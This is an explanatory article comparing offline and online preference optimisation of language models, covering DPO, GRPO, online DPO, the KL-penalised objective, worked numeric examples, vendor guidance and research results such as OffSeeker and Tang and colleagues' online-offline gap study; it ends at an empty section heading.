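# Offline and online preference optimisation: cost, stability and use on subjective tasks

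## Preference training, and what offline and online mean

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. A developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text, then uses examples to teach it to follow instructions, and then uses these comparisons to improve its answers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons typically cost less to collect than expert-written answers, and that training on them can make a model's answers better than the examples it learned from.

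Developers get the comparisons in two main ways. In offline training, they collect responses and judgements once, before training starts, and reuse them. In online training, the model generates new responses as it learns, and a scoring system rates them immediately. Offline training is simpler and cheaper. Online training has performed better in many experiments, though researchers disagree about why and how much of the advantage depends on fully fresh data.

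OpenAI's InstructGPT set the early pattern in 2022. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the three steps: instruction training on roughly 10,000 examples, a scoring model built from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and online training against that model on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from November 2024, used about a million instruction examples and about a million preference pairs, followed by a short run on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. By 2026 the parts of the process were still much the same, but the leading developers were running many rounds of training, and several were merging specialised models into one at the end.

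### Policies, pairs and scores

Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, so a three-token response with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. To sample a response, the computer draws one token at a time according to the token probabilities, which is why the same prompt can yield different responses. All the training methods discussed here change the probabilities the policy assigns.

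Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to imitate chosen example responses, which may come from a person or a stronger model. It minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over the examples, which raises their probability but doesn't show the policy what a worse answer looks like.

A preference pair consists of one prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected one tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. The label records which response was preferred, but not by how much.

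To get from pairs to scores, most methods use the Bradley-Terry rule. It belongs to a family of choice models that researchers first used to describe how people tell physical stimuli apart and how they choose a means of transport. Each response has a score r, and the chance that a rater picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

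The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the polite reply scores 2.0 and the rude one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the rule predicts that raters will pick the polite reply about 82 per cent of the time. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50 per cent. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

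A reward model is a separate model that learns such scores by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the preference pairs. With the scores above, the penalty for the email pair is 0.20; if the two scores were swapped, it would be 1.70. Once trained, the reward model can score any response, including ones no person has seen. The rule behind it allows for noise in each judgement, but it assumes that all raters share one scale for every response, and it cannot represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

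A developer can also skip the reward model and ask a language model, known as a judge, which response is better. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave Google's PaLM 2-L a description of a good response and two candidates, and asked for the number of the better one. Because the order of the candidates affects the answer, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. The judge agreed with human raters between 69 and 73 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. A judge is also easy to redirect by changing its prompt. When Guo and colleagues edited the prompt to favour very short answers, the trained policy's responses shortened from about 120 tokens to about 40, with some loss of quality.

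The choice of scorer depends on the task. A verifiable task is one whose answers a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result. A subjective task, such as the request in Lambert's *Lecture 8* for "a short poem about an optimistic goldfish", has many acceptable outputs, and reasonable people disagree about their quality.

### The shared objective

A policy trained only to raise its reward would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to score highest. Developers hold it back for two reasons: the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and the starting model already has abilities worth keeping. So they keep a frozen copy of the model, usually the one that comes out of SFT, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. This copy is the reference model, π_ref. The objective is to maximise

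E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of responses sampled from the policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model makes unlikely. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase its reward.

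To illustrate the trade-off between reward and KL penalty, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one scoring 1 and the other 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. With β = 1, a policy identical to the reference model has an average reward of 0.5 and no KL penalty, for a total of 0.5. A policy that always gives the better response has a reward of 1 but a KL penalty of 0.69, which leaves a lower total of 0.31. The best policy gives the better response 73 per cent of the time and has a total of 0.62.

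The general solution multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the toy case, β = 10 raises the probability of the better response from 50 to only 52.5 per cent, while β = 0.1 raises it above 99.99 per cent. Nobody can carry out the rescaling for a real model, because it requires a sum over every possible response, so practical methods have to approach the solution indirectly.

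Two methods recur in the debate, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GRPO samples several responses per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Lambert stresses that DPO addresses the same KL-penalised objective as the reinforcement-learning methods. Developers usually run DPO offline and GRPO online, but DPO works on fresh pairs as well as stored ones, so its loss function does not determine whether training is offline or online.

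### Three differences under one name

When people compare offline with online training, they often change three things at once: who wrote the responses, when the developer collected them, and who labelled them. To separate these, we can consider a developer who is training a small model and wants pairs of poems for the goldfish prompt.

Preference data is on-policy if the model being trained, called the policy, wrote the responses, and off-policy if another model did. Lambert's lecture shows two goldfish poems, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which would be off-policy for a developer training any other model. Guo and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as the policy and found that it gave markedly lower probability to text from PaLM 2-S than to its own. Much of the training on off-policy pairs therefore goes into responses that the policy would rarely have produced.

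Preference data can be both on-policy and offline. Suppose a developer samples two poems from the starting model for each of several thousand prompts, asks a colleague to mark the better poem in each pair, and saves the results to a file. Training then runs for a thousand steps on that file. The data is on-policy because the developer's own model wrote every poem, and offline because nothing in the file changes after training starts. By step 500 the policy may be producing quite different poems, and the file contains no judgements of them.

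Whether Monday's poems count as on-policy depends on the definition. Guo and colleagues count data as on-policy only if the current version of the policy produced it, so the poems become off-policy after the first update. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* records a looser usage, common in preference tuning, that covers responses sampled from the starting checkpoint. The looser sense is more useful for sorting datasets, because the strict one makes every offline dataset off-policy and so doesn't distinguish Monday's poems from the pair in the lecture. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates the source of the responses from whether the dataset is fixed.

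The opposite combination, training that is online but off-policy, also exists. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* describes a system that generates new responses while the policy trains on slightly earlier ones. The training is online in the ordinary sense because the system keeps collecting responses, but each response comes from a slightly outdated version of the policy.

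Offline datasets differ in which models wrote the responses. UltraFeedback, an early and widely used dataset, contains responses from models other than the one being tuned, and a frontier model chose the preferred ones. The Tülu 3 team used a larger pool that included responses from the model they were tuning. For Olmo 3, released in 2025, the developers took every preferred response from Qwen 3 32B and every rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Lambert explains that they did this on the theory that the gap in quality between responses matters more than which model wrote them. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) keeps the method fixed and varies the source of the responses, reporting two consecutive rounds of DPO in all four orders of on-policy and off-policy responses.

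Before training, a person, a reward model or a judge can compare two goldfish poems. Online training needs these comparisons while it runs. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps, or some 256,000 samples, before a policy's behaviour visibly changed, and few developers could pay people to label that many samples while a training run waits. Online training on subjective tasks therefore relies almost entirely on models for its labels.

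In Guo and colleagues' main comparison, the offline policies learned from stored pairs that people had labelled, while the online policies learned from their own fresh responses, labelled by PaLM 2-L. The source of the responses, the timing and the labeller all changed together, so the result cannot show which of them mattered.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) designed a tighter test in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using the same loss function for both approaches. A large preference model stood in for the human raters and labelled a fixed set of pairs. The offline policy trained directly on those pairs. For the online policy, the researchers trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to label new responses. The online policy therefore saw new responses, but their labels came from a less accurate source and added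 no new information from the simulated raters. Ordinary online training against a fixed reward model also uses new responses with human judgements as old as those in an offline dataset.

### The scale from offline to online

A developer can also refresh the data periodically. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, placed offline and online training on a single scale according to how often this happens. Their system keeps two copies of the policy, one that learns and one that generates responses. Every s training steps, it copies the latest weights from the learner to the generator.

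- Offline training is s = ∞. The generator never changes, and all the responses come from the starting model.
- Online training is s = 1, with a refresh after every step.
- Semi-online training covers everything in between. Lanchantin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 100.

In the goldfish developer's thousand-step run, with s = 100, the poems come from ten successive versions of the model, and no poem is more than 99 steps out of date when the policy learns from it. A larger s lets the developer generate more responses in parallel, because the generator does not have to wait for the learner.

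The same s can correspond to different numbers of passes through the training prompts in different experiments. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, one pass took only 32 steps, so s = 100 would have meant about three passes between refreshes. Iterative DPO, an older practice, trains on a whole dataset before generating a new one, which puts it towards the offline end. Tang and colleagues consider the boundary between offline and online blurred in practice, and describe an offline algorithm with repeatedly updated data as effectively online.

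The scale measures only timing. It has no natural place for a dataset such as UltraFeedback, whose responses come from other models, because even at s = ∞ the responses come from the model the policy started from. The value of s also doesn't determine whether the reference model is updated. Lanchantin and colleagues kept it frozen in some runs and updated it along with the generator in others. The KL penalty normally measures the distance from the original model, but if the reference is updated, it measures the distance from a recent checkpoint, and the policy can end up much further from the original.

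## The case for a fixed dataset

Offline and online training usually maximise the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty. If a developer could find the policy that maximises it from stored comparisons alone, sampling fresh responses would take more computation to reach the same answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that this is possible under certain assumptions, with a loss no more complicated than the one used to train a reward model. Offline training is also practical because many organisations already have suitable comparisons and can train on them as often as they like.

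### From a reward to a loss on the policy

As an equation, the best policy for the shared objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the rescaling term, the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response y. Nobody can compute this sum for a real model.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for the reward gives

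r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term contains the log-ratio, which measures how much more likely the response is under the best policy than under the reference model. The second term is the same for every response to the prompt. In the earlier toy case, two responses score 1 and 0 and are equally likely under the reference model. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, so their log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. Adding log Z(x), which is 0.62, to each log-ratio gives the original scores of 1 and 0, as the formula requires.

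Z(x) is still in the formula, but the Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between two rewards. When we subtract one reward from the other, β log Z(x) cancels:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β [log(π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − log(π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x))]

In the toy case this gives 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1, the correct difference, without computing Z(x).

The last step puts the trainable policy π in place of π* and looks for the weights that make the recorded judgements most likely. The DPO loss for one preference pair is

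−log σ(β [log(π(winner|x) / π_ref(winner|x)) − log(π(loser|x) / π_ref(loser|x))])

This is the reward-model loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. In principle, restricting rewards to this form loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by a fixed amount per prompt predict the same judgements and lead to the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, they proved that every group of reward functions equivalent in this sense has a member of the form β log(π/π_ref).

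### One pair, worked through

Suppose a developer trains on a pair of poems about goldfish with β = 0.1. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero. The predicted chance that the winner beats the loser is therefore 50 per cent, and the loss is 0.69.

After some training, the preferred poem has a log-ratio of +3 and the rejected poem has a log-ratio of −2. The policy now gives the preferred poem about 20 times its reference probability and the rejected poem about a seventh of its reference probability. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by β gives a margin of 0.5. The predicted preference is σ(0.5), or 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47.

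Each update raises the preferred poem's log-probability and lowers the rejected poem's. The weight on the update depends on how wrong the current prediction is, and falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.38 once the prediction reaches 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. With β = 1, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 5 and a predicted preference of 0.993, so the pair would hardly affect the policy any more. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

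The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the preferred poem and −6 for the rejected one would give the same loss of 0.47, even though the preferred poem has become less likely. This drop in the preferred response's probability is one of DPO's known instabilities.

Two variants change the loss or the data it needs. Azar and colleagues proposed identity policy optimisation (IPO) in 2023. Its squared loss is lowest when the gap equals 1/(2β), so in this example IPO would stop at a gap of 5, while DPO would keep widening it. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), DPO does this because it has too little to restrain it without a separate reward model, and it can end up always giving the same response. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) doesn't need pairs. According to *Relative Preference Optimization*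 (2024), it maximises the usefulness of individual responses, using a value function from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

### What leaves the training loop

InstructGPT and many later systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that involves four models. The policy writes responses, a reward model scores them, and a value network predicts the finished response's reward from each partial response. The training system uses this prediction to credit the policy only for doing better than expected. The reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.

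DPO removes the sampling, the reward model and the value network. It needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to existing text. A computer can calculate these for all the tokens of a stored response in parallel, whereas it has to generate a new response one token at a time. Because the reference model is frozen, a developer can compute its probabilities once and save them. GRPO also removes the value network, but it still has to sample responses and score them.

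Rafailov and colleagues tested whether the simpler method, DPO, lowered quality, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In their cleanest test, GPT-2 Large was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO gave the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that used the true reward. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 per cent of comparisons.

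Later evidence is less favourable to DPO. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a comparison on Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, with the rest ties. Rafailov and colleagues had earlier worked with the same data. The publicly available PPO model they tried did no better than Pythia-2.8B, the untuned base of their DPO model, so they used the best of 128 sampled responses as a stand-in for PPO. The early results therefore show that DPO was much easier to get working, but they are weaker evidence that it beats well-tuned online training.

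### Data that already exists

Companies that run a chatbot often collect preference data as part of normal operations. Microsoft notes in *Direct preference optimization (preview)*, a documentation page for its cloud customers, that many customers struggle to produce enough examples for supervised fine-tuning but already have preference data from user logs, A/B tests or small annotation projects. A test in which users choose between two answers yields a preference pair directly, but a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings usually has only one response per prompt, which suits KTO better than DPO.

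A developer can reuse a fixed dataset for many runs. If one run uses β = 0.1 and the next uses β = 0.5, both learn from the same responses and labels, so the effect of changing β is easier to isolate. The developer can also read the pairs and remove bad ones before training, which is impossible for responses that the policy has yet to write.

The data can come from a model other than the one being trained. For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues reused human judgements of text from a similar but separate model. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations from an unidentified language model. They first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses in those conversations and used the result as the reference model, to reduce the mismatch between the stored text and the text their model would generate.

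### What the vendors' advice rests on

OpenAI and Microsoft have both recommended DPO for subjective tasks. According to OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), DPO works especially well when quality is subjective, tone and style matter, or several outputs would be valid. OpenAI listed "tasks with subjective quality" as a poor fit for supervised fine-tuning, and tasks without clear feedback as a poor fit for its reinforcement service. Microsoft recommends DPO where there is "no clear-cut correct answer". It also describes DPO as faster than reinforcement learning from human feedback and "equally effective at alignment", but cites no evidence for that claim.

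The OpenAI guide includes a test on customer service for a fictional company with a very cheerful brand. OpenAI generated 500 pairs of replies with GPT-4.1 mini, prompting it to be outrageously friendly for the preferred reply and terse and unsympathetic for the rejected one. OpenAI then trained the same model on 400 of the pairs, with β = 0.1. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored replies to the test questions from 0 to 4 for enthusiasm. The average score rose by 0.45 from 2.525.

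The test shows that DPO can shift a model's tone with a few hundred pairs, but OpenAI compared the tuned model only with the untuned one. It didn't try online training, or supervised fine-tuning on the cheerful replies, which it recommends as a first step before DPO. GPT-4.1 mini had written those replies in response to a one-sentence instruction, and OpenAI didn't test the much cheaper option of keeping that instruction in the prompt instead of training.

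Microsoft's *DPO Fine-Tuning the Adventure Works Trail Guide* similarly compares a model only before and after DPO, with no other training method alongside. Developers use 275 pairs to correct a hiking assistant that talks down to its users. Microsoft reports that the untuned GPT-4.1 mini used an appropriate tone in 38 per cent of its replies, against 72 per cent for the larger GPT-4.1. The evaluation code takes its 50 questions from the training file, so a better score after DPO could partly reflect memorised examples. In a February blog post, Microsoft (2026) rated the computing cost of DPO as moderate, supervised fine-tuning as low and reinforcement fine-tuning as high, but gave no measurements.

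This advice is best read as guidance on choosing between the services that the two companies sold, since none of it is based on a comparison of fixed and fresh preference data. A customer with a file of preferred and rejected replies, and no reliable way to grade new ones, had good reason to choose DPO from those services.

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI, organisations that had never used the platform have been unable to create training jobs since 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI extended the restriction to organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will stop working on 14 January 2027, when OpenAI shuts down the underlying models. The closure applies to every kind of fine-tuning job, so it isn't a judgement on DPO.

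### A research agent trained on fixed pairs

Research agents are a much harder test of fixed data. These models answer a question by searching the web, reading pages and reasoning over many steps. Developers often train them online, with live searches during training, but in *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent entirely offline and released it in January 2026.

Zhou and colleagues first built a system that explores the web and turns obscure facts into difficult questions, and used it to produce 66,000 questions. On a sample of these, an existing agent needed an average of 11 tool calls, such as web searches, to reach an answer. They then collected 33,000 successful research sessions from proprietary models and used them for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

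To build the preference data, Zhou and colleagues had the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times. A stronger language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The researchers then paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, and kept only the pairs in which the preferred attempt had the higher score. This left about 21,000 pairs for DPO. The data was on-policy in the looser sense, because the starting model had written every attempt, and offline, because the dataset stayed fixed once DPO began.

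Their closest online-trained rival was WebExplorer-8B, a model of the same size. The scores are the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly on its first attempt.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker after supervised fine-tuning | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B, trained online |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
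| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent won on three benchmarks. DPO improved OffSeeker on all six, by an average of 2.2 points, but OffSeeker already had most of its ability after supervised fine-tuning. DPO also helped at other sizes, adding 5.9 points on GAIA to a 4-billion-parameter version and 3.0 points to a 14-billion-parameter one.

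Zhou and colleagues also compared OffSeeker with larger agents. On BrowseComp-ZH, it narrowly beat WebSailor-32B, an online-trained model four times its size, by 26.6 to 25.5. But the best online-trained agents scored far higher. WebSailor-V2, which has 30 billion parameters, scored 44.1 on that benchmark and 74.1 on GAIA. Online training had raised those scores from 28.3 and 66.0. DeepDive-9B gained much less from online training. Its BrowseComp-ZH score fell from 15.7 to 15.1, while its XBench-DeepSearch score rose from 35 to 38.

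These agents differ in size, data and starting model, so the figures can't isolate the effect of fixed data. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO for 50 steps to measure its cost, which was about $350 in search fees, but their main results don't include a version of OffSeeker trained online on the same questions. Producing the fixed pairs also required live searches, although later runs can reuse the pairs for free. OffSeeker does show that a small team can build a competitive agent of this size without online training. The benchmark questions have definite answers, so the result provides little evidence about tone or humour.

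### What the equivalence assumes

The main theoretical objection is that DPO matches reward-based training only under ideal conditions. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved the equivalence for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO, but only for the global minimum, the lowest loss any policy could reach. To get the same policy in practice, a developer needs enough data to settle which responses are better and a network flexible enough to represent the best policy.

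An example from Zeng and colleagues shows what can happen without enough data. A prompt has three possible responses. The reference model produces the first two with probability one half each and never produces the third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second response has zero probability, however the policy divides the rest between the first and the third. A policy that gives the third response 90 per cent of the time and the first 10 per cent therefore minimises the loss, though nobody has judged the third response. Reward-based training rules this out, because the KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy uses a response that the reference model never produces.

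In a real model no response has a probability of exactly zero, but the same weakness remains. Online training measures KL on the responses the policy currently produces. As Tang and colleagues point out, an offline loss restrains the policy only through the responses in the dataset, so it can miss changes elsewhere. A related problem arises when the network isn't flexible enough to represent the best policy, because it will then make errors somewhere. DPO keeps those errors small on the stored responses, while online training keeps them small on the responses the policy is likely to give.

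Some of the criticism of DPO also applies to the KL-penalised objective it shares with online training. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, considered a reference model that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. They proved that, under mild assumptions, any loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO must make the model worse on the first group if it improves the model on the second. The exact solution to DPO is also the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, so online training towards that objective would face the same trade-off, even with fresh data.

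Zeng and colleagues, who include Stefano Ermon, one of DPO's inventors, conclude that developers shouldn't use DPO when the dataset covers the possible responses poorly, and that getting the most from a model appears to require reinforcement learning. A defender of fixed data can accept the first conclusion and still question how widely the second applies. A reward model trained on the same pairs also lacks direct evidence about responses that people haven't judged, so online training helps only if the reward model scores those responses accurately. Developers can also improve coverage before training by sampling the pairs from the starting model, as Zhou and colleagues did. This defence is most convincing for modest changes of tone, where the starting model already produces the preferred style some of the time and the policy can stay close to the responses that people have judged.

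## The case for sampling from the model being trained

Online training scores the policy's current responses, so it can discourage a new fault or reinforce a new improvement, which a fixed dataset can't do. Its supporters claim that this produces better responses from the same human judgements. They also argue on theoretical grounds that each improvement in the policy makes the next batch of samples more informative.

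### One step of online training

Suppose a developer trains a model on the goldfish prompt with GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The current policy writes a group of eight poems, and a reward model scores them 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. The mean is 5, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 2. Each poem's advantage is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

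A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the score of response i and G is the size of the group. The best poem has an advantage of +2 and the worst has −1.5. The update raises the probability of the tokens in poems with positive advantages and lowers it for poems with negative ones. The two poems that scored 5 have an advantage of zero, so their scores don't push the policy in either direction.

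After the first small update, the policy differs slightly from the version that wrote the poems. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying the advantage by a ratio, ρ, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that sampled it (*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization*, 2025). GRPO also clips the ratio to a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, to limit how much one batch can change the policy. If a token in the best poem had a probability of 0.10 when sampled, raising it to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. For a token in the worst poem with the same starting probability, lowering it below 0.08 gains nothing.

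*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), a paper on language models and the game of Go, gives the full objective. Training maximises the average, over many prompts, of

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t { min[ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

In this formula, |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i, t counts through them, and ε sets the clipping range (0.2 in the example). Because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, the objective stops rewarding a change in the right direction once it passes the clipping range, but still penalises a change in the wrong direction. If the probability of the token from the best poem fell to 0.05, the objective would still push it back up.

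The last term is the KL penalty. According to the gradient in *DeepSeekMath*, the first update on a batch pushes each token's log-probability in proportion to A_i + β(π_ref/π − 1). With β = 0.1, a token at twice its reference probability has 0.05 subtracted from its advantage, and a token at half its reference probability has 0.1 added. The system then discards the eight poems, samples new ones from the updated policy and repeats the cycle.

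GRPO averages within each response first, so a token in a 100-token poem has four times the weight of a token in a 400-token poem. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries have moved to a version that weights every token equally. Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation also favours prompts on which the scores vary little. If the eight poems had scored 5.02, 5.04, 5.04, 5.04, 5.05, 5.05, 5.07 and 5.09, their advantages would not have changed, even though such small gaps could easily be noise in the reward model.

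PPO uses the same clipped ratio as GRPO but calculates advantages with a value network, so they can differ between tokens in one response, whereas GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt, since a response's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. PPO systems also usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss, as *Part I* (2025) describes.

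### Online DPO

Online training can work without a reward model or a group of eight responses. In the method Guo and colleagues proposed in 2024, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the system takes one step on the ordinary DPO loss. It then discards the pair and samples a new one from the updated policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the formula, which is the same as for offline DPO except that both responses come from the policy itself. The same loop also works with the IPO loss.

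Guo and colleagues found that this method beat both offline training and conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback in human evaluations on several tasks, though the offline runs also used different labels. The form of the feedback also seems to matter. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked the AI labeller to score responses instead of choosing between two. The scores agreed with human judgements more often than the choices did, and a policy trained on them beat Guo and colleagues' method in tests judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

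### A comparison at equal KL divergence

A 2024 study by Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind framed much of the later dispute. It compared offline and online training, using the IPO loss for both. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human raters, while the policies and the online labeller had 770 million parameters each. The four public datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chat Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

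Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the supervised model they all started from, because a policy can often gain reward by moving further from its starting point. They measured quality by having the simulated rater compare each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts. For both approaches, quality first rose with KL and then fell as the policies over-optimised. At a given KL, the online policies were generally better, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two.

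Poor tuning of the offline runs is an unlikely explanation. The researchers tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for offline training, but only one configuration for online training. However, they did not equalise compute, and online training used more.

In a video game, an online learner has an advantage because it sees the real score of each new action. Here, the online policy's labels added no information to the simulated rater's original judgements, so the source of its advantage was less obvious, and Tang and colleagues set out to find it.

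### Five possible explanations

Online training might do better simply because it sees a wider variety of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled pair from an online run and used the pairs as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run almost exactly, since the same model receives the same updates. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, the offline policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to online performance. Their curves show no harm from a small amount of shuffling, which suggests that responses can be slightly out of date. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta later tested this directly.

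The researchers also tested whether the stored responses were too poor to learn from. They sampled both responses in each pair from a policy that had finished online training, and had the simulated rater label them. These responses were much better than those in the original dataset, but the offline policy trained on them improved only slightly on the supervised model.

They then varied how similar the responses were to those of the supervised model that training started from. Pairing a response from that model with one from an online policy at 800 steps worked much better than pairing responses from policies at 800 and 4,000 steps, although both kinds of pair had a clear contrast between responses. The original dataset was also hard to beat, probably because the supervised model had trained on its responses and wrote similar ones. For a fixed dataset, similarity to the supervised model's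 responses therefore mattered more than quality.

The loss function might also have contributed to offline training's worse results, since IPO works by widening the gap between a winning and a losing response. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. Online training still did better on most datasets, though on Chat Arena offline training was as good or slightly better. With this loss, training on shuffled online data closely matched online training. The variety of responses therefore explains more of the difference between online and offline training for some losses than for others.

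Increasing the model size didn't remove the gap either. The researchers trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters as well as the original 770 million. Larger policies learned much more from the shuffled online data on two of the three datasets. The gap between online training and training on the ordinary offline dataset narrowed too, but more slowly. The experiments can't show whether it would close with even larger models.

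The remaining explanation concerned accuracy at telling good responses from bad. The online labeller was more accurate than an offline policy of the same size, but this revealed a stranger difference between the two approaches.

### Better classifiers, worse writers

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also classify pairs of responses by which one has gained more probability relative to the reference model. On the original dataset, Tang and colleagues found that offline policies identified the preferred response 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Online policies did so about 50 per cent of the time or slightly less, no better than guessing, yet they generated better responses. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy correlated little with response quality.

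The researchers' explanation is that an offline policy can master a fixed set of pairs, whereas online training keeps replacing them. Once an online policy learns from one batch, its next samples are different, so it never becomes good at sorting any particular set of responses. It does, however, keep moving probability towards the better of the responses it is likely to write.

Offline training improves writing less directly than online training does. The stored winners became less likely in every run, and the drop was steepest for offline policies. These policies often widened the gap between winner and loser by making both less likely, especially the loser, which shifted probability to responses outside the stored pair.

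Probability lost by the stored responses can move to a better one. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with three equally likely responses, where the second shares features with both the first and the third. If the data shows that the second beats the third, training can lead the model to favour whatever distinguishes the second from the third, and the first has even more of it. A suitable update might change the three probabilities from 33 per cent each to 67, 24 and 9. Both stored responses have become less likely, while the probability of the best response, which was never in the data, has doubled. This works only if the model generalises correctly, and a fixed dataset provides no check on the response that gained probability.

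Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is fundamental, but they don't think offline methods necessarily do worse, since a developer can choose or refresh the data more carefully. Their models were small even for 2024, and the raters were simulated. Other researchers attribute much of the gap between online and offline methods to the loss function and the quality of the preference model.

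### How better samples lead to better samples

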